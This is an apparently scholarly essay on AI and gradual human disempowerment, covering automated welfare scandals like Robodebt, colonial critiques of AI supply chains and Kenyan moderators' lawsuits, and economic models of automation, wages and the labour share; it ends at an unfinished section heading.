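Kulveit and colleagues predict that governments will serve citizens less as governments come to need citizens less. These scandals can't test that prediction, though they resemble early examples of it because states replaced officials with software and then treated people badly. Australia needed its citizens no less in 2016 than in 2014, and its government chose Robodebt to save money. The scheme's victims already had little political influence, and governments were harsh to poor people long before computers. The harm also came largely from systems that worked badly, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry most about systems that work well. States that can fund themselves without taxing workers are a better place to look for evidence.

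The scandals do support one part of the argument, that officials who do the work can object to it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Australia, saw that Robodebt was producing false debts and repeatedly warned her superiors. They ignored her, but a department without compliance officers would have had nobody in her position to warn them or to testify later.

People outside government also got several of the schemes reversed. Legal aid lawyers brought a test case against Robodebt, and the government conceded in November 2019 that the debt was unlawful. Labor promised a royal commission and set one up after winning the 2022 election. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. In the Netherlands, journalists and a few persistent members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Michigan stopped leaving fraud decisions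 to software in August 2015, under pressure from claimants and federal officials.

These corrections came slowly, and they depended on judges, reporters and voters whom the government could not simply ignore. If AI also took over much of the work of courts and newspapers, a scheme like Robodebt might last longer. But human institutions did not always help. Until October 2019, the Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld the rule that made parents repay everything. Two months after the cabinet resigned, voters again made the prime minister's party the largest in parliament.

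## Colonial and imperial readings of the AI supply chain

Australians could vote out the government that ran Robodebt, but the people in Nairobi who screened violent videos for Facebook have no vote in the United States, where its parent company, Meta, is based, and Meta maintains that it never employed them. Many scholars describe such arrangements as colonialism. They use the word for at least three separate claims, about data, AI's supply chain and AI research, and evidence for one often does little to support the others.

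### Three uses of the word "colonial"

Data colonialism is the thesis that taking data from human life continues the colonial appropriation of land and labour. Its main proponents are the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who set it out in *Data colonialism* (2018) and their book *The Costs of Connection* (2019). European empires seized land, silver and forced labour, which helped to build industrial capitalism. Companies now take records of what people do, buy and tell each other, and Couldry and Mejias expect these records to support a new stage of capitalism in the same way.

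Couldry and Mejias (2019) told an audience at Harvard that the term "data colonialism" was "not really metaphorical". They compare online terms of service to the Requerimiento, a declaration demanding that Indigenous people submit or be enslaved, which Spanish conquerors read to them in a language they could not understand. Because people everywhere produce data, the thesis applies to phone users in London as well as in Kenya. They applied it to the American government in *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (2025).

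In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, describes AI as an extractive industry that follows routes empires established. Victorian companies, for instance, insulated undersea telegraph cables with gutta-percha, a latex from trees in colonial Southeast Asia, and felled the trees until they were scarce. The journalist Karen Hao extends the comparison to the companies themselves in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI based on about 300 interviews. She thinks AI companies resemble empires because they claim resources that are not theirs, exploit labour, control what people can learn about AI and justify all this as progress.

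A reader can accept this without accepting that collecting a Londoner's search history is a form of colonialism. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias (2022) reject Crawford's suggestion that talk of data colonialism can obscure historical colonialism.

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) examines how people design and test AI, building on "coloniality", the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's term for colonial hierarchies of race and knowledge that outlived colonial rule. One of its examples is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election, aiming to use them in Britain and the United States. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), Abeba Birhane argued that imported systems bring their makers' idea of what Africa's problems are. In a 2022 study of 100 influential machine-learning papers,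 she and her colleagues found that only 15% connected the work to a need in society and 1% discussed how it might do harm. Those priorities are narrow, but that could be for commercial or academic reasons unrelated to empire.

These differences affect what would count as a remedy. A company that paid its data labellers well and bought its minerals responsibly would address many of Crawford's and Hao's objections, but hardly any of Couldry and Mejias's.

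### Minerals

The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines around 70% of the world's cobalt, is the usual example of the start of the AI supply chain. Outsiders have been extracting its wealth since King Leopold II of Belgium took its rubber, and Chinese companies now own most of the large cobalt mines. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries for cars and phones, so AI accounts for only a small part of the demand. The places that supply AI's minerals also only partly overlap with the territories of old empires. Crawford begins her own account at a lithium mine in Nevada.

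Congo's government has also used its position as a cobalt supplier in a way no colony could have. It suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October, and the price more than doubled within the year. The people who dig the ore may not share in the gain.

### The people who label the data

AI models learn partly from examples that people have prepared. Workers outline pedestrians in street photographs, rank a chatbot's answers, and read descriptions of abuse so that a filter can learn to recognise it.

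Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, spent five years studying such workers in the United States and India for *Ghost Work* (2019). They combined interviews with surveys and experiments on four platforms, including Amazon Mechanical Turk, where software assigns small tasks and workers are paid by the piece. Workers spent unpaid hours looking for tasks and could lose their accounts, along with money owed to them, without learning why. Many helped one another and shared warnings about bad clients. Gray and Suri argued that automation keeps creating this kind of work because each newly automated task exposes another that software can't yet do.

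Kotaro Hara and colleagues (2018) calculated earnings from the records of 2,676 Mechanical Turk workers. The median was about $2 an hour, counting the time workers spent looking for tasks and doing tasks that clients refused to pay for. Most Mechanical Turk workers were American at the time, which does not fit well with a picture of rich countries exploiting poor ones.

Milagros Miceli, a sociologist at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin and at DAIR, studies who decides what data labels mean. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), she and Julian Posada analysed 210 sets of instructions and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients, mainly in Argentina and Venezuela. Clients set the categories, and workers who questioned them risked losing their pay or their accounts. A worker in Caracas may therefore have to sort faces into racial categories that make sense mostly to an American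 client, and in such cases the supply chain carries the assumptions that Mohamed, Png and Isaac describe.

James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant interviewed people throughout the AI supply chain for *Feeding the Machine* (2024). In Gulu, northern Uganda, they met Anita, who earns just over a dollar an hour marking the moments in video footage when drivers' attention lapses. Mercy, a moderator in Nairobi, had to review a post about every 55 seconds during a ten-hour shift. One day she opened a video of a fatal car crash and recognised her grandfather.

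The client pays far more than the worker receives. *TIME* reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and abuse. The Kenyan workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, or 11% to 16% of that price. Sama said the fee also covered premises, managers and benefits. It has also defended its treatment of moderators, saying it offered four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Such a job can be better than the local alternatives and still be a bad one. Fairwork, a project directed by Graham that rates employers, gives Sama 3 out of 10.

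AI developers have since begun to hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and check harder examples, often in rich countries and at much higher rates. But low-paid work continues, and *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) describes AI's African data workers as underpaid.

### The moderators' cases in Kenya

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He says Sama dismissed him for trying to form a union. About 185 more moderators sued in March 2023, after Sama stopped moderating for Facebook and laid them off. They allege that a blacklist kept them out of the same jobs at Majorel, Meta's next contractor. They want $1.6 billion in compensation. A psychiatrist who examined more than 140 of them diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder, though the court has not yet ruled on that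 evidence.

Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it had no operations there and did not employ the moderators. The Court of Appeal disagreed in September 2024 but refused to make the companies keep paying salaries while the case continued, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*.

Less than three months later, President William Ruto announced that Sama had come to him about its legal troubles and that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". He said the law had already changed, but it had not yet. Business Day's *Inside Kenya's hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) reports that workers asked the High Court to stop the bill and lost in June 2026, that the National Assembly passed it on 19 August, and that it was awaiting Ruto's assent in late September. The bill would make contractors such as Sama answer for workers' claims, and Internazionale's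 *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) concludes that this in effect frees Meta from liability.

The moderators have made some progress in court. In 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination, as allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators* reported. The case returned to court on 19 October with none of the allegations yet established, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court*. In November the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights group, called for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing, as Ngugi (2026) wrote in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

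Sama had meanwhile kept other work for Meta, mostly labelling data for AI. Meta ended that contract in April 2026, and Sama gave notice of 1,108 layoffs. Weeks earlier, Kenyan annotators had told Swedish media that they saw people undress in footage from Meta's smart glasses. PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya* found that some staff blamed colleagues who had talked to the press, although Sama's managers never connected the two events. The workers had little power to keep their jobs, even though AI developers may find data workers indispensable as a group.

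### Data centres and foreign providers

Hao reports on a data centre that Google planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, during a long drought. Residents campaigned successfully against the water it would use. In 2024 an environmental court told officials to reconsider the permit, and Google announced that it would start again with an air-cooled design. Hao's book at first overstated the data centre's water use relative to the district's by a factor of about a thousand, because of a unit error that the writer Andy Masley pointed out in 2025 and Hao acknowledged.

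Most countries have no AI-specialised data centre to bargain over. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, at Oxford University, found such centres in only 32 countries in 2025, and American and Chinese companies ran most of the centres. Governments in the remaining countries have to rent computing power from abroad.

Business Day found at least 12 publicly documented meetings, agreements and partnerships since 2023 between Kenya's government and Microsoft, Google, Amazon, TikTok or Starlink. Microsoft agreed to provide cloud technology for farming tools that use data on weather, pests and harvests. One related service, KuzaBot, texts advice to farmers and could carry advertisements from advisers linked to seed and pesticide companies. Neither Microsoft nor the ministry would release the full agreement. In August 2026, Amazon's cloud business signed an agreement with the authority that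 runs Konza, a planned city south of Nairobi. Amazon says the agreement covers training and carries no financial commitment. Even if that is true, officials who have trained on one company's cloud will find it easier to buy from that company later.

### Is this really colonialism?

The communication scholars Segura and Waisbord argued in 2019 that data companies' methods are not colonialist, because historical colonialism rested on conquest, slavery and mass death. They prefer the term "data extractivism". Couldry and Mejias reply that colonisers' methods always varied, and that law and scientific classification partly replaced physical force as colonial societies developed. They see the core of colonialism as the belief that the world's resources are there for a particular few to take. They add that data companies need less violence because two centuries of capitalism have already prepared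 the way for them.

This reply saves the thesis by treating as marginal the feature of colonialism that many of its victims would have mentioned first. It also doesn't address another difference, which is that a farmer who loses her land can no longer farm it, whereas a person whose searches Google records has lost nothing she could use before. Viljoen's account of data explains the harm better because it concerns what those who hold the records can do to people.

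A second worry is that the analogy treats unlike cases as alike. The sociologist Antonio Casilli warned in 2017 against calling every unequal relation between countries neocolonial. Calzati's *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* argues that Couldry and Mejias's idea of colonialism is too fixed, especially when they write about China. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* points out that more than half of Americans own shares, directly or through pensions, and so profit from the companies that collect their data. Couldry and Mejias answer that data companies' ambitions are global and that people resisting them locally need an equally global theory. But a theory that broad cannot easily explain why a Kenyan moderator's trauma is so much worse than the collection of an American's shopping records.

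Casilli also complained that crude talk of colonialism treats formerly colonised countries as victims incapable of acting or changing. Congo's cobalt quotas and the Chilean court's ruling support him, as does Brazil's 2024 block on Elon Musk's social network X, which lasted until X complied with court orders. *Digital Bandung*, named after a 1955 conference of Asian and African states, in effect replies that a better history of empire would include such governments. Empires usually ruled through local intermediaries, or compradors, who gained something from the arrangement.

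Ruto's promise to Sama fits that description well. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs and has effectively taken Meta's side. The government had a real choice, and its decision may leave the moderators with fewer parties to sue.

### Which humans lose power?

Kulveit and colleagues warn that humanity could lose its influence, but many people have never had much influence. In an interview with Bianet, the feminist scholar Neda Atanasoski criticises "technoliberalism", her and Kalindi Vora's term for an outlook that treats all human labour as equally endangered by automation. She thinks this outlook ignores how race, gender and colonial history expose some people far more than others. She also worries that proposals such as a universal basic income treat automation as inevitable and displace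 discussion of exploitation.

The objection applies directly to implicit alignment. Output per person is about $2,200 a year in Kenya and about $85,000 in the United States. If spending steers what an economy produces, the average American has nearly forty times as much influence over production as the average Kenyan. By this measure, an economy could meet "what humans want" well while leaving what Kenyans want largely unmet, so anyone tracking human influence would need separate figures for countries and classes.

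Kulveit and colleagues never claimed that everyone has equal influence. They can reply that even a small influence is worth keeping, and that the people who have least may find it hardest to survive losing it. Their critics also sometimes speak of humanity as one subject. Couldry and Mejias (2019) begin *Making data colonialism liveable* by describing a transformation that "humanity" is undergoing. Elsewhere they quote the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe, who argues that a condition colonial powers once imposed on people of African origin is now becoming general. If he is right, the two positions are compatible, because lawyers and executives in rich countries could become as powerless as colonised people were.

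The objection is strongest on the question of who would receive help. Kulveit and colleagues consider a state that taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income. Kenya cannot easily tax profits that companies earn and report in California, so Kenyans who lose outsourcing jobs to AI could receive nothing.

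## Economists on automation, wages and who gains

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take income from workers nearly everywhere. Economists have argued for two centuries about whether machines do this, and much of their disagreement about AI comes from disagreement about earlier machines. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, and Pascual Restrepo of Yale have given the most influential recent account.

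### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, divide production into tasks and ask whether a person or a machine does each one. In many older models, by contrast, technology makes workers more productive at whatever they already do.

In a simple model, an economy has 100 tasks and spends the same amount on each. If people do 60 of them and machines do the rest, workers receive 60% of national income and owners of capital receive 40%. The workers' part is called the labour share. If machines take over five more tasks, the labour share falls to 55%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. The opposite, the reinstatement effect, occurs when firms create new tasks that people do better than machines, such as programming the new equipment. If five of these replace five old machine tasks, the labour share returns to 60%.

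A lower labour share doesn't necessarily make workers poorer, because automation also raises total income. Suppose national income is $100 billion and workers receive 60% of it. If automation cuts their share to 55%, they break even if national income grows to just over $109 billion. But if the machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace, income might grow to only $101 billion, and workers would receive about $55.6 billion. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation", meaning technology that is good enough to replace people but doesn't raise productivity much. Self-service checkouts are a common example, since the shop saves on wages mostly by getting customers to do the scanning. As long as plenty of other work remains for people, machines that raise productivity only slightly can therefore hurt workers more than machines that raise it a lot.

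Equal spending is a simplifying assumption that isn't always realistic. If machines make some tasks so cheap that total spending on them falls, a larger part of spending goes to the tasks people still do, and the labour share falls by less.

### Have new tasks kept up?

Automation has not steadily reduced the labour share. In the United States, it rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, despite enormous advances in machinery. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) report in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that it then fell from 58% to 52% of national income between 1981 and 2016, and from 74% to 46% in manufacturing. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth in demand for labour since the late 1980s to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

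They infer the number of new tasks indirectly, from changes in each industry's labour share that prices can't explain. Other economists have tried to count new work directly, using job titles in the US census. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) summarises research by David Autor and colleagues, who found that about 60% of Americans working in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. In their data, the share of labour in titles added in the previous decade rose from 3.8% in 1990 to 11.4% in 2000. But Jeffrey Lin, using different lists of titles, found that new work fell from 8.2% to 4.4% between the same two years. Given this disagreement about the 1990s, researchers are unlikely to be able to say how fast AI is creating new work now.

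A new job title may also bring workers little benefit. Amazon's warehouse pickers have a new occupation, but almost anyone can learn it quickly, so it pays badly. The people who get the new jobs are often not those who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation mostly removed factory and clerical work, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that required more education.

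### What industrial robots did

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, measured how industrial robots affected whole local economies. These robots are reprogrammable machines that can weld, paint or pack without an operator, and American firms added about one for every thousand workers between 1993 and 2007.

Firms might buy robots where wages are already rising or business is already bad, so comparing towns with many robots to towns with few could mislead. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore estimated each area's exposure to robots without looking at what its own factories bought. They combined the area's mix of industries before robots became common with how quickly each of 19 industries adopted robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States. An area full of car factories counted as highly exposed because European carmakers bought many robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo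 then compared jobs and wages across 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, as MIT Sloan describes.

| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | In the local area | Across the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with jobs | −0.39 percentage points | −0.2 percentage points |
| Wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost per robot | about 6 | about 3.3 |

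The national losses are smaller than the local ones because robots in one area make goods cheaper for people elsewhere. The national estimates are also less certain, because Acemoglu and Restrepo needed a model of trade between areas to calculate them. The local estimates assume that nothing else hurt the same industries in the same years. This is plausible, since the exposed areas were not doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, and the results hold when the car industry is excluded. Other machinery and computers did not have the same negative effects. This supports the task model, in which workers lose when machines replace them rather than whenever firms invest.

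The effect was also small, about two fewer jobs for every thousand people over 14 years, and the results differed in other countries. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in several countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of less skilled workers. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in 2021 that new service jobs made up for the factory jobs that robots replaced. Many factory workers stayed with their employers and moved to other tasks.

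### Benanav's objection

In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), the historian Aaron Benanav blames the world's shortage of good jobs on slow economic growth rather than automation. By the 1970s, in his account, countries had built more factories than world markets could support. Manufacturing then grew more slowly, and no other sector replaced it as an engine of growth. Most people can't afford to stay unemployed for long, so they take insecure, poorly paid work, mainly in services.

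Benanav's argument depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose output per factory worker rises by 3% a year. If factories' total output grows by 5%, they need about 2% more workers, but if it grows by only 1%, they need about 2% fewer, even though automation is no faster. Benanav argues that rich countries moved from something like the first case to something like the second. If faster automation had caused the loss of factory jobs, output per worker should have grown faster, but its growth slowed.

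This is a good explanation of why factory employment shrank. It is less convincing for the whole economy, because workers who lose their jobs to so-so automation may move into less productive work, so that average productivity barely rises. Weak demand also doesn't explain why factory workers' share of what factories produced fell so far, though weaker unions and cheap imports might explain part of the fall.

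Benanav's case is mostly about the past, so it can't show that AI will be as unimportant as earlier automation was. If AI raised output per worker by 10% a year, demand would probably not keep up in most industries, and automation would then be a good explanation for lost jobs.

### Who chooses the technology

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, a fellow 2024 Nobel laureate, ask why technology sometimes creates work for people and sometimes mostly replaces them. They argue that people, mostly those with power, choose the direction technology takes. They reject the idea of a "productivity bandwagon", in which higher productivity automatically raises wages. In their view, productivity gains raise wages only if the technology makes employers want more workers and those workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share.

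The cotton gin, a machine from the 1790s that separated cotton fibre from seeds, shows why both conditions matter. It made cotton far more profitable in the American South, so planters wanted many more workers. But their workers were slaves, and the planters expanded slavery westward and drove them harder.

British handloom weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century, as employers stopped needing their skill. The new textile mills mainly hired children and unmarried women at low wages. Workers did better later in the century, when railways, engineering and office work created new tasks. Acemoglu and Johnson also credit trade unions and the extension of the vote.

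Power includes the ability to persuade. Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had built the Suez Canal, convinced French investors in the 1880s that he could dig a canal without locks through Panama. About 22,000 people died, and his company went bankrupt. Acemoglu and Johnson think leaders of the technology industry have similar influence today, and that many of them share a vision of machines that match or surpass people at everything. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, quotes Acemoglu as asking "Which humans? Whose objectives?" even when AI systems do things their makers did not intend.

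The history is persuasive evidence that technology can take different paths, and the difference between German and American experience with robots fits this well. But the history is less useful for choosing a path in advance. Nobody in 1890 could have listed the jobs that electricity would create, and a government that subsidised "job-creating" inventions might easily have picked the wrong ones. Even Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), which defends Acemoglu against attacks in *The Economist*, calls his proposals "all too vague".

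### AI that helps workers

In their February 2026 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns a high wage only if it is useful and scarce. American school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, largely because controllers need years of training.

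The paper imagines three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay is $79,000:

- One gives such detailed instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the repairs. Airlines then have no reason to pay for trained mechanics.
- Another helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults. It makes their skills more useful, but it also lets novices compete for work that only experienced mechanics could do before.
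- A third teaches mechanics to service spacecraft, a growing field in which hardly anyone works yet.

Only the third tool clearly helps workers without hurting others, because it creates new tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues admit such tools are probably rare, and their real examples are closer to the second tool. For example, an AI assistant developed by the engineering company Schneider Electric reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to increase demand for engineers and electricians, but they have no data on wages and concede that it might also increase the number of people who can do the work.

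Acemoglu and colleagues think companies build too few pro-worker tools, partly because AI researchers treat human-level AI as their highest goal. Taxes also favour machines. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but software and equipment at about 5%. ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026) summarises a separate essay in which Acemoglu describes a coordination problem. Technology companies expect businesses to want automation, while businesses expect technology companies to offer nothing else, so neither plans for anything different. Acemoglu and his colleagues propose a fairer tax code, public investment in AI for health care and education, stronger antitrust enforcement and protection against companies that copy workers' expertise.

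Taxing labour and machines more equally is a good idea even if nobody can predict which inventions will create jobs. Their claim that AI will usually work better as an assistant than as a replacement is less convincing. They argue that a replacement must be almost flawless, whereas an assistant can make mistakes and still be useful. This is a reason for optimism only while AI makes many mistakes. As it becomes more reliable, employers will be able to use it without a worker in more jobs.

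### Acemoglu's small forecast

Acemoglu's worries about the direction of AI do not come from a belief that it will transform the economy soon. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated its effect on productivity over ten years by multiplying three numbers:

1. AI could do or help with tasks that make up about 20% of work in the US economy.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all work.
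3. AI would reduce the cost of each of these tasks by about 14%.

The result is a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade. Acemoglu lowered this to about 0.5% because the early studies of AI had mostly tested easy tasks. He expected GDP to rise more, by up to about 1.5%, because firms would also invest in new equipment.

The formula is reasonable, but its result depends almost entirely on the inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's forecast with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in the same year. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, or about 7% over a decade, roughly ten times Acemoglu's.

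Acemoglu still defended his forecast in October 2026, although he called it "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*. He says AI has yet to show up in productivity statistics and most firms using it see no real gains. Inc. Russia reports that he accepts models have improved faster than he expected, but sees few applications that firms can easily adopt. He compares AI to electricity, which only about half of factories and homes used in the 1920s, some forty years after the first central power stations opened.

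This is a fair defence of the second number, which concerns how quickly firms adopt AI. The first number, 20%, is harder to defend because it depended on how far AI would develop by the end of the 2020s. If models are already ahead of his expectations, it may well be too low. Two years of disappointing statistics also can't show whether the effect will be small or just late.

Acemoglu does not seem fully committed to the small forecast. He told CBS in the autumn of 2026 that AI could triple unemployment within ten years if governments do nothing, according to Watson's *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen*. Tripling would take unemployment from 4%, for example, to 12%, while automating 5% of work would raise it to only about 9%, even if nobody who lost a job found another. He may regard 12% as a bad case rather than a prediction. Other economists also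 disagree with each other. Watson reports a London School of Economics review of 74 studies, in which estimates of AI's effect on employment ranged from a 20% loss to a 25% gain.

### If AI could do all the work

New tasks can restore the labour share only if people do them. If AI could do all tasks, both old and new, the task model would have no reinstatement effect, so economists need different models for that case.

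Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz analysed how machines that replace workers could affect wages in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017). If a machine can do everything a worker does, nobody will pay the worker more than the machine costs, so wages may fall as machines get cheaper. Machines also need land, energy and raw materials. If these are scarce, demand from machines could raise their prices until a worker's wage no longer covers the cost of living. Korinek and Stiglitz do not think this is inevitable, because society as a whole would be richer and could compensate everyone who lost. They suggest taxing windfall gains, such as rising land values, and changing patent rules so that inventors keep less of the benefit. Their model can't be used to predict whether governments would do this, because that depends on politics.

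Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages but pessimistic about the labour share. He assumes that computing power ("compute") keeps growing without limit and that we reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all economically valuable work given enough compute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend him for defining AGI in economic terms.

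Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand if the economy is to keep growing. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which might include live performance and hospitality. If people did all the bottleneck work, growth would eventually stop because the number of people is limited. AI therefore ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

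Wages do not fall to zero, because compute used for one job can't be used for another. Suppose one unit of compute produces $10 of output a day, and doing an electrician's job takes 20 units. An electrician who does the job herself frees those units to produce $200 a day elsewhere, so she can earn $200 a day. Supplementary workers earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise AI would take over their work too.

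Now suppose there are 100 such workers. Together they earn $20,000 a day and do work that would otherwise take 2,000 units of compute. If the economy also has 2,000 units of actual compute, total output is $40,000 and the labour share is 50%. When compute grows to 198,000 units, output rises to $2 million. The workers still earn $20,000, but the labour share is now 1%. It keeps falling towards zero as compute grows, and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

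Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. Workers could in principle leave and set up an economy without AI, where they would produce what they produce today. In a competitive market, firms would therefore have to pay workers as a group at least that much. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if the separate economy has to compete with AI for land or energy, but he replies that combined income from wages and land would still rise, because people own the land. That doesn't help people who own no land, which is the situation Korinek and Stiglitz worry about. Total wages can also rise while particular workers lose a great deal, especially if a sudden advance automates the last task their skills were good for.

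The collapse of the labour share could be a long way off. Restrepo estimates that today's computers can together perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, computing capacity would have to grow roughly 80,000-fold to match the brains of everyone alive. AI may need far less compute than a brain to do the same work, in which case the collapse would come sooner and wages would be lower.

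Restrepo, who has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025, suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. Without such a policy, nearly all the gains from growth would go to the owners of compute. He also thinks people would lose the sense that others depend on their work. They would lose bargaining power too. In the example, a strike by all 100 workers would at first cut output by half. Once the economy had 198,000 units of compute, the same strike would cut output by only 1%, even though each worker's wage was still $200 a day.

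## AI as one more institution, like markets and bureaucracies

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat AI as a machine that takes over tasks. Other scholars compare it with the impersonal systems that people already live under, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections. Nobody decides the world price of wheat, for example, yet it can ruin a farmer who has done nothing wrong. If AI is another system of this kind, people have at least two centuries of experience with the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

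### Large models as social technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to treat large models as minds in the making. A cultural technology, such as print or a library, lets people use what others have learned. A social technology, such as a market, also reorganises information so that millions of strangers can coordinate. Large models do both. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

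Social technologies work by discarding information. A baker can tell from the price that flour is scarce without knowing about the drought that caused the shortage, and an election reduces millions of opinions to one winner. These summaries can leave out problems that cause harm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the growing problems in the housing market.

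Farrell and his co-authors contrast all this with an intelligent agent, which can perceive a changing world, revise its beliefs and form new goals. They accept that an artificial system might do these things one day, but they think that making current models bigger won't be enough. This is the weakest part of the paper, because developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and connect them to tools that let them act. The statement that models "simply sample and generate text and images" describes these systems poorly. The comparison with markets still holds, because it concerns how a system affects relations between people, whether or not the system thinks.

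### Who gains from a crude summary

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, developed the comparison in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026). They want researchers to find out what information each system discards and who gains as a result.

Their best example comes from William Cronon's history of Chicago. Nineteenth-century traders sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. This helped honest traders, but it helped the owners of grain elevators more. Suppose wheat must be at least 90% clean to count as top grade, which sells for $1 a bushel, and the next grade sells for 80 cents. An elevator owner buys 1,000 bushels that are 96% clean and 500 that are 80% clean, for $1,400 in total. Mixed together they are just over 90% clean, so he can sell all 1,500 bushels for $1,500. He makes $100,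 and the farmer who grew the cleanest wheat gets nothing for the extra quality.

Farmers felt that the grain elevator owners were stealing from them but struggled to explain how such a technical-looking system was rigged. Farrell and Shalizi expect citizens to have the same difficulty with AI, since even its developers often can't tell what a large model leaves out. They also expect people in unusual situations to suffer most, because developers train these models to do well on average. A caseworker who meets a strange case can reconsider what the rule is for, whereas software may apply its usual pattern with no sign of uncertainty.

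### Why AI might not simply replace officials

Some AI enthusiasts think a bureaucracy passes orders down and distorts them a little at each level. On this view, AI agents would be an obvious improvement because they would do exactly what the leader wanted. Shortly after Donald Trump won a second term, either Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to the Department of Government Efficiency whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026.

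Farrell and Shalizi answer by drawing on the work of Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and early AI. Officials rarely receive a finished plan to carry out. The War Production Board, for example, had to divide American resources between military and civilian use, and no formula could determine how many refrigerators a tank was worth. Officials at every level make political choices like this one, and better software doesn't make those choices purely technical.

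AI might not help leaders see what their officials are doing, either. China's leaders have rewarded provincial officials for economic growth, so the officials learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders asked a language model to assess those officials instead, the officials would tailor the documents it reads. Such distortions can be deadly, as they were under Mao, when provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

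This is a good argument that AI won't make government frictionless, but it gives little reason to think people will keep governing. Whether to build tanks or refrigerators has no correct answer, but a state could still let a model decide, just as it could leave the decision to a committee. The choice would still be political even though no person was making it.

### States and corporations as artificial agents

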